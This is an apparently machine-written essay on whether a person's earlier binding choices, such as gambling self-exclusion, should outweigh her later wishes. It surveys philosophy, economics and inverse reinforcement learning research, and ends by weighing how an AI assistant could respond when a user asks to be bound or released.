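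Watson replaces orders of desire with a distinction between wanting and valuing. A person's values are the aims and principles that she would say, when calm and not deceiving herself, make up a good and defensible life. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet without thinking there is anything good about doing so. Watson thinks people usually first ask which course of action is most worthwhile, and only then want the matching desire to prevail. If the gambler thinks her life goes better without betting, that first-order judgment is her reason for wanting the urge to fail.

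Watson's distinction between valuing and wanting gives a defender of the binding choice a better argument than Frankfurt's. The gambler's Sunday exclusion should have more authority than her Friday bet if the exclusion expresses what she values and the bet expresses only what she wants. But Watson concedes that the difference is hard to describe in terms of behavior, since someone who values a thing is also disposed to pursue it. People can also value what they crave. They value a good dinner partly because they get hungry, and the gambler may value betting on Fridays partly because it excites her.

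Watson also describes desires that temporarily color a person's judgment, so that she thinks something worth doing only while she wants it. If Friday night is the only time the gambler defends betting, that is a reason to discount her defense. By the same test, one should discount a judgment against gambling that she holds only while she feels sick about her bank balance.

### Calm, distance and cost

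A defender of the binding choice could reply that people are usually in a good position to judge when they bind themselves, because they are calm, away from the temptation, and give something up to do it.

People often aren't calm when they bind themselves. Many join BetStop in a crisis, and Schelling counts anger, disgust and religious fervor among the passing moods in which people do things they later regret. He suspects that tattoos appeal to some young people because they are permanent, and he worries that enforceable vows would encourage the same kind of showing off. He also sees something "slightly desperate" in the subject, and expects the most mature and stable people to be the least interested in binding themselves by law.

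How people feel when they choose can affect even choices made well in advance. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a field experiment in which Read and van Leeuwen let workers choose a free snack for delivery at a set time a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. Remorse can probably affect what someone rules out for the next year in the same way.

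Judging from a distance has its own problem, which Schelling illustrates with a scene from an early film of *Moby Dick*. Sailors hold Captain Ahab down while a blacksmith sears the stump of his leg with a hot iron, although he begs them not to. Schelling first thought this an easy case, since in Ahab's place he would have thanked the sailors afterward. He then noticed that he could say this without fear only because nobody was about to burn him. The thanks don't settle the matter either, because a patient who has thanked everyone and then learns that his other leg needs the same treatment may want to take his thanks back in case people treat them as consent.

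Schelling notices a similar bias in his own work. He is always awake when he writes about people who can't get out of bed, so his writing leaves out the view of the self that would rather sleep. Researchers who interview gamblers when they aren't gambling, and philosophers who write about them at a desk, have the same bias.

What someone gives up for a commitment device is evidence of how strongly she wanted it, but it doesn't show that she was right to want it, since gamblers also give up a lot of money to bet. Schelling reports in a footnote that Elster proposed treating the "self" that plans ahead as the authentic one. Typically this self makes arrangements to restrain the other, which thinks only about the present episode. The proposal works for a man who eats whatever is in the house. It works less well for the customers who gave BetStop incorrect details to keep betting, since they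 were planning ahead too. A drinker who hides a bottle on Monday for Friday is also arranging his own later choices, and nobody would side with him for that reason.

### Whether either side is the real person

Schelling doubts that one of the two selves has to be false. He considers a gravely ill patient who pleads at night to be allowed to die and at midday is relieved that nobody acted on it. The night may distort his judgment, or by day he may have forgotten how bad the pain was. Schelling thinks both wishes may be authentic, in which case other people have to deal fairly with two sets of needs. He knows of no way to weigh one self's gains against the other's losses, just as economists can't measure whether one person enjoys a meal more than another does. He admits that he is taking sides when he favors the Ahab who wants to live.

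People who side with the binding choice or the behavior it blocks may also have their own interests in the outcome. Schelling would rather live among people who drive carefully, finish their work and don't smoke near him, so he has reasons to support their resolutions whether or not the resolutions are good for them. A gambler's husband benefits when she keeps to her self-exclusion, and a bookmaker profits when she gambles despite it.

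Schelling does take a side in some cases, though. He imagines a patient allergic to anesthesia who signs a request, before witnesses, that surgeons continue the operation however much he begs them to stop. Schelling expects the surgeons to honor the signed request. The pain will be brief and the benefit lasting, and the patient will soon return to the view he held when he signed and be grateful. A defender can therefore rely on these features instead of the claim about authenticity. The gambler's case shares them if she regrets her Friday bets every Saturday, although the lesson of Ahab's thanks applies to her regrets too.

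Infante and colleagues make a different argument against the idea of a real self. They criticize behavioral economists' common practice of treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and trying to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. They argue that this practice pictures a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that nobody has explained the psychology of this inner agent.

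In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and cash valued it at $3.12. The gap looks irrational, but it doesn't show whether the first price is too high or the second too low. With electricity tariffs, by contrast, a household that pays more than it needs to for the same power has made a mistake, because everyone agrees that cheaper is better. The gambler's choice is more like the mug case. Economists might say that she would stay home if she had complete information and complete self-control, but "complete self-control" already assumes that the plan is right and the bet is the lapse.

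In *On the Econ within*, the philosopher Hausman (2016) questions three of their claims: that reconstructed preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence for claims about these preferences, and that policy should make it easier for people to choose instead of trying to satisfy such preferences. Hausman accepts reconstructed preferences as a way to measure welfare but has serious doubts about using them to steer people. On that view, one could think the gambler is better off at home without thinking anyone has the right to keep her there.

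A defender of the binding choice can also point out that the gambler filled in the self-exclusion form herself. A bookmaker who turns her away is acting on her actual request, not on a guess about what an ideally rational version of her would want, which is an advantage over most paternalism. But she also makes an actual request when she later tries to bet, and the bookmaker still needs a reason to prefer the earlier one.

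### Grounds for setting a choice aside

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a criterion for welfare that relies only on choices. One option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. The gambler prefers staying home when she decides on Sunday and betting when she decides on Friday, so neither option is better by this criterion. But if she would rather stake $20 than $200 whichever day she decides, the smaller bet is better for her.

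To rank betting against staying home, one has to exclude either the Sunday choice or the Friday choice from the evidence. Some would exclude Friday's because temptation distorts it, and others would exclude Sunday's because people think too abstractly about pleasure that is days away. Bernheim and Rangel hold that the pattern of choices can't show which one to exclude.

Asking her which choice she wants to count doesn't settle the matter. If she answers before Friday, she is again choosing in advance, and the dispute is about whether choices made in advance should have more authority. Treating her answer as final assumes that choices about choices deserve more weight than the choices themselves. Justifying that assumption by appealing to a still higher-level choice leads to the same infinite regress that Watson found in Frankfurt's theory.

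Counting how often the gambler holds each preference is no better. She opposes the bet on every day except Friday, and economists sometimes use a count like this to favor the long-term preference. Bernheim and Rangel object that there are many ways to count. If one counts only the occasions on which she decides whether to bet, her Friday preference is the more common one. A rare viewpoint can also be the best one, as when someone understands her options only if a friend explains them in a particular way.

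One of their theorems favors a person's earliest choice, but it gives no evidence that she judges better when she is younger. The theorem concerns a person with present bias who spreads her spending over a lifetime, and it counts only decisions that fix the whole remaining plan at once. Under these conditions, a lifetime plan is best exactly when she would choose it in the first period. She can choose between plans that differ from the beginning only in that period, because she can't later choose her own past, so no later choice competes with her first one.

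Bernheim and Rangel accept evidence that a person misunderstood her options as one reason to discard her choice. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into traffic after looking only to the left, but this doesn't show that they wanted to be hit. They make a similar argument about addiction, citing evidence that repeated drug use disrupts the brain system that learns which cues predict a reward, causing the system to malfunction when those cues are present. They would therefore ignore choices an addicted person makes near the cues and rely on choices made elsewhere, including precommitments.

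This is the best support for binding in any of these works, because it doesn't depend on disapproving of the drug. But applying it to the woman on the register would require similar evidence about gambling, and even then it would cover only the bets she makes when something has triggered the urge. The same standard can also count against a binding choice, for example if she signed up believing that the register covered offshore sites.

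### A woman with anorexia who locks away food

Suppose a woman with anorexia locks up her food, gives the key to a housemate and tells him to refuse if she asks for it. At midnight she is hungry and asks. She made the arrangement when she was calm, long before she got hungry, and she gives up a great deal to keep to it. She may also have what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, because she doesn't want to act on her hunger. The housemate should still give her the key, so these features aren't enough to give a binding choice authority.

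A defender can answer that she only seemed calm. Schelling remarks that a phobia of fat tests people's usual sympathy for abstinence, and such a fear doesn't go away between meals. The illness may also distort her view of her body and her judgment of the danger of starving, which would be the kind of evidence Bernheim and Rangel ask for. On this answer, the binding choice has more authority only if nothing has impaired it, so anyone who enforces it has to look for impairment on Sunday as carefully as on Friday.

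The answer doesn't cover a woman who can describe the medical risks accurately and still wants the housemate to keep the key. He should give her food anyway because her life is in danger, even if he finds no flaw in how she decided. A defender of binding choices has to accept that the harm limits her choice's authority here, however well she made it. But the defender can point out that binding can also protect her. If she had asked during a recovery for others to help her eat in a relapse, the housemate could act on her own request.

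### A man who blocks dating sites out of shame

A man who is attracted to men grew up in a family that condemned it. One evening, ashamed after an hour on a dating site, he installs a blocker and has a friend set the password. A week later he asks the friend for it.

Watson observes that people can be as estranged from their upbringing as from their appetites. Someone who sees no reason to stay married may still recoil from divorce because he learned as a child that it was wicked, and may feel guilty if he goes through with it. Wanting something only because of one's upbringing isn't the same as valuing it. If the man with the blocker sees nothing wrong with dating men when he thinks about it clearly, his visits to the site express his values and the blocker expresses an old inhibition. In that case the friend should give him the password. Setting up the block when the desire was weak didn't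 help him judge well, because he still felt the shame.

The case is harder if the man sincerely believes that same-sex relationships are wrong. By Watson's definition, that belief can be one of his values, wherever it came from. Watson contrasts a man who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil, and sees no reason to act on them, with a celibate who knows he is giving up something good for a life he thinks is better. A defender of binding choices can support the celibate's use of a blocker without supporting everyone's. The defender can ask whether the man expects the block to change whom he is attracted to, whether he has ever met a happy gay couple, and whether he would still want the block if his family could never find out. If better information or more privacy would make him drop the block, his choice rested on a mistake or on pressure.

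The friend may not be able to find any of this out. Schelling suggests comparing how likely each error is and how much damage it would do. If the friend wrongly hands over the password, the man may feel guilty for an evening and can block the site again the next day, but wrongly withholding it may help keep him alone for years. A gambler who is wrongly released from her commitment can lose her savings, so in her case the comparison may favor holding her to it.

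### A young Russian who gives away his land

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to, and tells her to regard the man who asks as a corrupted later self.

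The young man has thought about his ideals, stands to give up a fortune for them and understands the document he signs, so nothing here resembles illness or shame. But the older man who asks for the land back may be just as thoughtful. If he has come to reject socialism, his wants match his values, so he isn't giving in to temptation by Watson's standard. He also differs from Schelling's surgical patient, because he may never return to his earlier values and be grateful that he was held to the document. The case therefore suggests that a binding choice shouldn't automatically override a lasting and considered change of values.

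A defender of the binding choice can point to the wife's promise. She made it to the young man, and Parfit thinks she could reasonably believe that the older one can't release her from it. The promise gives her a reason to refuse, but it doesn't show that her husband judged better at twenty-five than at fifty. The peasants may also have a claim to the land, and reversing the story tests how much that claim affects our judgment. Suppose a young landowner fears that he will become generous with age, and makes his wife promise never to let him give anything away. If it now seems obvious that she should let the older man have his way, then the first young man's side was attractive because the gift was just, not because he had bound himself.

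The defender's better answer is that the young man foresaw how his values would change. If years of comfort have made the older man fond of being rich, he has given in to a slow temptation, and his wife has some reason to hold him to the plan. If he has learned that the peasants would lose the land to moneylenders within a year, he knows something that the young man didn't. Schelling gives similar examples of a person who vows never to smoke and then learns that he is terminally ill, or that tobacco can't harm him.

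The gambler could change her mind in this way too. Suppose that eight months into her exclusion, she calmly says that she has paid her debts and would like to make small bets at the races with her sister. Her earlier decision is a reason to ask what has changed and to check a week later that she still wants this. If she does, and nobody has pressured her, her request in March to be excluded no longer has more authority than what she says now.

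## How a preference-learning algorithm would read a binding choice

A preference-learning algorithm may have only a record of the gambler's bets and the date she joined the self-exclusion register, with no way to ask whether she has really changed her mind. To infer goals from such a record, researchers mostly use inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm looks for the goals that best explain a person's actions, given a model of how she chooses. The result depends heavily on that model, and the most common one doesn't account for people who restrict their own future choices.

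### One goal and random errors

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey this research alongside a branch of economics that developed separately and does much the same thing. In both fields, researchers assume that a person tries to get as much reward as she can, where "reward" means whatever she wants, and that random influences make her choices partly unpredictable. In the usual formula, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value to her:

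probability of an action ∝ e^(α × value of the action)

The number α measures how reliably she picks the best option. If it is 0, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost never errs.

Suppose the woman on the register bet on 40 of the last 50 Fridays. She was four times as likely to bet as to stay home, so with α set to 1, the algorithm calculates that a bet is worth ln 4, or about 1.4 units, more to her than an evening without one. Then she excludes herself for a year. The algorithm predicts that she would otherwise have placed about 40 more bets, so it estimates that she gave up about 55 units and gained nothing in return. Under the formula, the odds against that choice are roughly a trillion trillion to one.

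The learner can treat the register entry as a rare mistake and still infer that she likes to bet. Or it can infer that she hardly cares whether she bets and that most of her behavior is noise, which makes both acts less surprising. It can't infer that on Sunday she wanted to prevent what she would do on Friday, because the model gives her a single fixed goal. Someone with a single goal who decides against betting can just not bet. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, therefore cites commitment devices as evidence against the model. A person with a single goal might still join the register for some outside reward, like the Swedish applicant who needed a year's exclusion to get a debt settlement.

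More data doesn't correct an algorithm that wrongly assumes a person has a single goal. Peysakhovich simulated dieters moving through a grid that held a donut and a kale smoothie. Each dieter had an impulsive "system 1" that liked the donut and a deliberate "system 2" that wanted the smoothie, and overruling system 1 took effort. Dieters who started near the donut ate it, while those who started farther away walked around it. From many of these walks, a learner that assumed a single goal inferred that the dieters liked donuts. A learner that assumed two systems, and was given the way they interacted, inferred that only system 1 liked donuts.

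That success came on data generated by the same model the learner assumed. Peysakhovich also tried two mismatched versions, which were wrong about whether system 1 foresees that system 2 will resist it. One still ranked the dieters' preferences correctly, but the other inferred, like the single-goal learner, that the dieters liked donuts. Nobody knows which version is closer to real people, so a learner that allows for inner conflict can still be wrong about which side of the conflict reflects what a person wants.

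### Inferring goals, beliefs and biases together

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An algorithm that models all errors as random will infer that she wants to smoke, because her errors all go the same way. It may even predict her next cigarette very accurately.

Their own learner considers a large set of possible people. Each possible person puts some value on every outcome, has beliefs about the world, chooses with some degree of randomness, and is either unbiased, naive or sophisticated about time. The biased ones discount hyperbolically, which means that a reward d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. This produces the same kind of reversal as the β-δ model. The learner works out how likely each possible person would have been to do what the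 real one did, and then applies Bayes' rule:

P(person | actions) ∝ P(actions | person) × P(person)

The last term is how probable the learner considered that kind of person before it saw anything.

In their main example, Alice sets out by the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a donut store on the way and eats there. Neither preference alone explains this, since she would have gone to a closer branch of the same store if she wanted donuts, and walked past this one if she preferred the café. Either her choices are very random or she is naive, meaning she didn't foresee how tempting the donuts would be at close range. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donuts, since she headed for it, but not much more, since she gave in.

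Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the donut store. Her detour is a commitment device. A learner can infer from the detour that she was avoiding temptation, but only if it can rule out other explanations. The longer route also leads toward a noodle shop that is closed. If Beth didn't know it was closed, she may have been going there for noodles and settled for the café. Similarly, someone might join BetStop only because it stops the marketing emails.

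Evans and colleagues then gave the learner three episodes, in which one person ate donuts twice and took the detour to the café once. The learner put the probability that she prefers the café at 0.59. A learner that doesn't allow for inconsistency over time infers that she prefers donuts and treats the detour as an error. The detour is strong evidence because a person who prefers donuts has no reason to walk around a donut store, whereas someone who prefers the café but is easily tempted might well do all three things. The learner therefore doesn't need a rule that favors binding, since one detour can outweigh two donut episodes when fewer kinds of people would take it.

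The 0.59 figure is not much better than even, and it depends on how common the learner assumes very random behavior to be. When Evans and colleagues showed the three episodes to 50 people, 54% thought she preferred the café, which is too close to half to mean much. In two other experiments, people who had seen earlier signs that Alice or Beth liked the café gave temptation as the best explanation, while those who hadn't were more likely to mention a false belief or an ordinary preference.

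This kind of algorithm also can't infer an explanation that is missing from its set of hypotheses. If none of them includes a gambler who self-excludes because her husband insists, the algorithm will infer that she recognized her own problem with self-control, even if she only wanted to avoid conflict with him.

### Why behavior fits more than one goal

Adding more kinds of people creates a different problem, because more accounts then fit the same record. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides any account of a person into a reward (what she wants) and a planner (everything that turns her wants into actions, including her biases). It proves that any reward fits any behavior, given a suitable planner.

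For example, three accounts predict the gambler's record perfectly. Perhaps she wants nothing, and her habits make her bet on Fridays and join a self-exclusion register one Sunday. Perhaps she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does each day. Or perhaps she wants the opposite of everything she does and always picks the worst option.

Scientists usually deal with absurd theories by preferring the simplest one that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce an account, and find that preferring the simplest account doesn't help. Each of the absurd accounts requires only a description of her behavior and a few more lines of code. They argue informally that a sensible account is probably longer, because it also has to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it operates. They also prove that reversing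 everything she wants in the sensible account, and having the planner pursue the opposite of whatever it is given, produces an account that is about as simple and predicts the same behavior. A learner that goes by simplicity therefore can't tell whether she wants to keep her savings or lose them.

More evidence doesn't help either. The blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains that if two accounts make identical predictions, no observation will change their relative probability. Her testimony has the same weakness in principle, since answering a question is another action that a strange enough planner could have produced.

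People can work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, which the paper calls normative assumptions. Evans and colleagues rely on one when they consider only people who pursue what they value, apart from the effects of noise, false beliefs and discounting. Another, much more disputed, assumption would be that what people arrange in advance is closer to what they want. Bernheim and Rangel reached a similar conclusion in economics, finding that the pattern of a person's choices isn't enough to determine which ones to exclude.

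Few people would take the absurd accounts seriously. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) shows that a learning algorithm can rule them out, be given exactly how a person discounts the future, observe her forever, and still be unable to determine what would be best for her.

Their example is a woman who can buy a gym membership, which costs her 1 unit, and then exercise, which costs 16 and brings a benefit of 30 one step later. She discounts hyperbolically, so payoffs one step away count for a half and payoffs two steps away for a third. Before she buys, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks better than going home. Once she has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. What she does depends on how she deals with this conflict:

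| Type of person | What she does |
|---|---|
| Resolute (sticks to her first plan) | Buys the membership and exercises |
| Naive | Buys the membership and goes home |
| Sophisticated | Goes home without buying, because she foresees that she wouldn't exercise |

All three have the same goals. An observer who saw the sophisticated woman walk past the gym might easily think she had no interest in exercise.

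The reverse also happens, as an invented second woman shows. She gets 1 unit of pleasure from buying a membership, perhaps because it makes her feel like an athlete. Exercising gives her 1 unit of displeasure and no later benefit. For her too, buying is worth 1 at the desk and exercising is worth −1 on the day. If both women are naive, they will buy memberships and skip workouts equally often, and make random errors at the same rate. But if they gave the future its full weight, the first would gain 14 by exercising and the second would lose 1. A learner designed to help each woman do what she would do without her bias should get the first to the gym and leave the second alone, but it can't distinguish them by their behavior.

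Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in nearly any setting that ends after a limited number of steps. For every set of goals, there is another that produces the same behavior but implies that an unbiased person should act differently. The exception is when the unbiased person's discounting over the first step happens to match the observed person's.

A binding choice can narrow this down if the learner makes one further assumption. Suppose that the gym also sells, for the same 1 unit, a contract that makes the workout unavoidable. The learner knows how the woman discounts and how random her choices are. From enough of her choices, it can then estimate that signing is worth 1 unit more to her than going home, and that exercising on the day is worth 1 unit less. If x is what exercise gives her and y is the later benefit, then

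−1 + x/2 + y/3 = 1

x + y/2 = −1

The only solution is x = −16 and y = 30. She weighs the same two payoffs differently when she chooses in advance and when she chooses on the day, so the two choices together determine both payoffs.

This works only if signing has no appeal apart from its effects. If she might also enjoy signing, there are three unknowns and only two equations, so her choices are ambiguous again. Carrera and colleagues studied a gym where many members accepted both contracts to come more often and contracts to come less often, and the assumption would have failed for them.

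### When longer use means lower welfare

Companies already infer what people want from their behavior, on a far larger scale than any of these experiments. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it to be kind, while the guest is hoping somebody will take it away. In their model, the platform wants only to please its users, so any harm comes from misreading them and not from greed.

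In the model, a user consumes a series of items, such as short videos. Her reflective system 2 gets an average value of v from each item as long as she still wants more, and after each item there is a probability q that she does. But there is also a probability p that the item hooks her impulsive system 1, in which case she goes straight on to the next one without deciding to. Each item takes time that she could have spent on something worth W. The expected length of a session, in items, is

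T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and her expected welfare from it is

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first part covers the time when she still gets something out of watching. The second covers the time when she is only hooked and gains nothing while losing W per item.

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.5, and the platform gradually makes its videos harder to stop watching:

| Chance that an item hooks her (p) | Items per session | Welfare per session |
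|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |

Her sessions triple in length while her welfare falls to zero. If p goes above 0.8, she expects visiting to leave her worse off and stops altogether, so a platform that judged by session length would see steady success and then a sudden collapse. But longer sessions can also be good for her. If p stays at 0 and better videos raise q to 0.75, she watches 4 items and her welfare doubles to 8. The platform can't tell from session length alone which kind of change it has made.

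Kleinberg and colleagues say they treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones. Their measure of welfare therefore leaves out whatever system 1 enjoys, unless system 2 values it too. So when longer use lowers welfare in the model, that is partly because of how they define welfare. The definition suits the guest who regrets the chips but fits the woman with anorexia very badly, since the part of her that plans ahead wants to starve. Peysakhovich, whose learner also has to be told which system to serve, attaches a similar condition to any claim about a dieter's welfare.

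Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest that platforms can learn from commitment devices, such as the break reminders that some platforms let people add to their own feeds. If more people add reminders as the platform makes its content more engaging, the platform can infer that it is increasing use in a way that makes them worse off. A rise is better evidence than the number of people who use reminders at any one time, because those who accept almost anything should be about equally common before and after. The platform would still have to check that the rise didn't happen because it had started to advertise the reminders. If the number doesn't rise, that is little evidence that users are fine, because naive users wouldn't see any need for reminders.

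### People who are still learning what they want

Most of these methods assume that a person's way of choosing doesn't change while the algorithm observes them. But the woman who takes a three-month exclusion, returns to betting, and then takes a longer one may still be learning what suits her. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer about someone like her.

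One of their models describes a person who improves with experience, so that her average loss, compared with making the best choice from the beginning, shrinks toward zero. The observer can learn which option is best for her by copying her most recent choice, but it can't learn how much better that option is. If she ends up excluded nearly all the time, her record could look the same whether betting is slightly worse for her or ruinous. That difference would matter a great deal to anyone deciding how strictly to enforce her exclusion.

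The observer can learn more from a person who still makes some errors after learning her own preferences, provided that she errs more often when two options are close in value. The frequency of her errors then shows how large the gap is, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can estimate it by averaging her choices. Applied to gambling, though, this method repeats the original mistake. If she relapses often, the observer will conclude that she is nearly indifferent between betting and not betting, when she may be strongly against it and badly tempted. Their results also assume that experience leads people toward what is best for them, but someone with present bias can know exactly how her last bet turned out and still bet again.

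Another possible reason for the Friday bets is that she doesn't look as far ahead as Saturday. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, built a learner that estimates how many steps ahead a person is planning and lets that number change with the situation. They tested it on recordings of 52 people playing a road-crossing game and 47 playing a highway-overtaking game. It predicted 65% of players' moves in the road game and 72% in the highway game, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard learner that assumes people plan indefinitely far ahead. Its estimates of foresight also correlated with players' self-reported anxiety and impulsive action.

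Prediction clearly improved, but the goals it inferred were consistent with those the standard learner had found. The gain came from a better account of how people plan. A learner can predict somebody's behavior well without identifying what she values, as in the case of the smoker who wishes to quit. The researchers also had little reason to expect people playing a game with a score to be in conflict with themselves.

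### How far a register entry should move a learner's estimate

Suppose a preference-learning algorithm is given some normative assumptions and used to estimate whether a particular gambler is conflicted, meaning that when she isn't about to bet, she would rather be stopped from betting. Using invented numbers, say that 300 of 1,000 heavy gamblers are conflicted. Without any prompting, 20% of them join a self-exclusion register, as do 2% of the other 700, who might join because of family pressure or because they misread the terms.

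| What the learner observes | Conflicted | Not conflicted | Probability of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| She joins unprompted | 60 | 14 | 81% |
| She doesn't join | 240 | 686 | 26% |
| She joins, then gambles anyway | 30 | 14 | 68% |
| She accepts a prompted offer | 150 | 210 | 42% |

Joining the self-exclusion register raises the probability that a gambler is conflicted from 30% to 81%, because conflicted gamblers are ten times as likely to join as other gamblers. Not joining lowers it only to 26%, because most conflicted gamblers don't join either. An algorithm that assumed gamblers who don't join are content would be wrong about a quarter of the time.

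The row on breaches is calculated as if half of the conflicted joiners gamble during their exclusion and all the other joiners do. Setting the others' rate that high makes a breach count as much as possible against her being conflicted, but it lowers the probability only from 81% to 68%. That is still more than twice the probability before the learner had any data about her. A breach would lower the probability further if conflicted people seldom relapsed, but about half of the self-excluders in the Swedish survey had gambled during an exclusion.

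The last row describes gamblers who are offered exclusion by somebody else, say in a pop-up on a betting site. If 50% of the conflicted gamblers accept, and 30% of the others do so out of politeness or carelessness, acceptance raises the probability that a gambler is conflicted only to 42%. The offer reaches more of the people who want to be stopped, 150 instead of 60, but each acceptance gives the learner much weaker evidence.

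The algorithm would learn more from a renewal. If half of the 60 conflicted joiners sign up again when their exclusion ends, but only 2 of the other 14 do, the probability that someone who renews is conflicted is 30 out of 32, or 94%.

The results depend heavily on how many gamblers join without being conflicted, which is the least certain number. If courts and creditors often demanded proof of self-exclusion, and 10% of unconflicted gamblers joined instead of 2%, the register would include 70 of them and the 81% would fall to 46%. A learner that applied one country's figures to another could make an error that large.

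To measure such rates, researchers would first need some way of telling who is conflicted. They might use a questionnaire or private interviews, but they would then be assuming that people's answers reflect what they want better than their behavior on Fridays does. The 81% depends on that assumption, and Bayes' rule doesn't test it. The 81% is also only the probability that she is in conflict, so it doesn't settle which side a learner should serve.

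### Whether binding shows that people want more than pleasure

A preference-learning algorithm trained on records of people betting, eating donuts and scrolling through videos might infer that they want pleasure. Binding choices seem to be evidence against this, since a woman who fills in a self-exclusion form on Sunday doesn't enjoy doing so and gives up a year of exciting Friday betting.

Her choice to bind herself counts against the idea that she always goes for the most pleasure available at the moment. But a hedonist, someone who wants only pleasure and freedom from pain, can care about next month as well as tonight. If Friday's bet would take away 5 more units of pleasure later than it gave her that night, as in the earlier example, and she knew she would give in, she would gladly bind herself. Binding can also spare her the unpleasant effort of resisting, as it does for the gamblers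 in Gul and Pesendorfer's theory who never bet. Both kinds of learner that allow for temptation would explain her behavior just as well if every payoff were a quantity of pleasure.

Binding is usually a means to something else, and a learner can easily mistake it for an end. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of Miriam, who gets vaccinated against the flu. A learner might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, when she only wants to avoid the flu. De Font-Reaulx proposes that learners represent what a person values for its own sake separately from what she values for its effects. The value of an outcome is then its own appeal plus the difference she expects it to make to other things she cares about.

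On this view, if the gambler thinks that exclusion will cut her chance of losing her savings from 50% to 10%, and keeping them is worth 100 units to her, exclusion is worth 0.4 × 100 = 40 units even if she dislikes it in itself. It would be worth nothing to her if she learned that it made no difference to that chance. A learner that had recorded "likes being excluded" would go on acting to keep her excluded even then.

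To test hedonism, a learner would have to trace the gambler's reasons to the last one. De Font-Reaulx quotes the philosopher David Hume, who described a man who exercises to stay healthy, and wants health because sickness is painful, but can give no further reason for hating pain. The gambler's reasons might also end in avoiding pain, if she wants her savings so that she can stop lying awake at night. Or they might end with her daughter's education, which she would want to pay for even if it brought her no pleasure. The learner couldn't tell which from her entry on the register, because it is the same in both cases.

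Some binding choices are harder for a hedonist to explain. Parfit's young Russian signs over to the peasants an estate that would have kept him comfortable for life. A hedonist can answer that he enjoys feeling generous, or would feel guilty if he kept the land. One test is whether he would still sign if he knew he would immediately forget doing so and never learn what became of the peasants. If he would, his reason can't be later pride or guilt. That leaves only the satisfaction of the moment of signing, which seems small compared with a fortune.

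If a learner may assign any amount of pleasure to any act, hedonism fits every possible record, and no binding choice can count for or against it. A hedonist could say that this moment must have been pleasant enough because the man signed. The same reasoning produces Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd accounts, in which a person wants whatever she does. Researchers can test hedonism only if they measure pleasure separately, for instance by asking people how they feel at random times during the day, and then check whether people bind themselves to things that bring them less pleasure overall.

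## What an AI system should do when a user asks to be bound or released

Suppose the woman on the register tells an AI assistant on Sunday not to help her with betting, even if she asks. At ten on Friday night she asks it to find her a site that will take a bet. From her record, a learner might estimate a 70% chance that she still wants the assistant to refuse. The assistant has to consider, as well as that estimate, how badly it would hurt her by wrongly helping or wrongly refusing, and whether an adult should need an assistant's approval to spend her own money.

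### Four ways to answer on Friday

The simplest policy is to obey the user's latest request. This suits a woman who has changed her mind, because she can bet at once without explaining herself, but it harms a woman who is relapsing, because the assistant helps her get around a precaution she took when she expected this Friday. The policy also makes the Sunday instruction pointless for everyone, since it can't restrain a user who can cancel it just by contradicting it.

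If the assistant enforces the earlier instruction instead, it protects her on a bad Friday but harms anyone who gave that instruction by mistake. She may have typed it with her husband watching, or in a mood that had passed by Monday, much as some people in the Peruvian snack experiment would have chosen differently a day later. The policy works worst when her circumstances change. Eight months later, the assistant would still refuse if she had paid her debts and wanted to place a small bet at the races with her sister, or if she had found a job writing about horse racing and needed the odds.

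When a woman who asked an assistant to keep her from gambling later asks to be released, the harm a refusal can do depends on what the assistant controls. If it only answers questions, she can use a search engine instead, so a refusal delays her by a few minutes if she has changed her mind and may do no more than that if she is relapsing. If it also manages her bank payments, a refusal could stop her from betting altogether, but a mistaken refusal would keep her from her own money.

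She and the assistant could also agree on Sunday that it will help her bet only if she asks and then confirms the request a week later. BetStop's seven-day wait before an early release is similar. In the earlier example of present bias, the bet is worth 1 unit to her on Friday if she can place it that night, but −3 if she has to wait a week, so she would have no reason to ask for release unless her view of betting had really changed.

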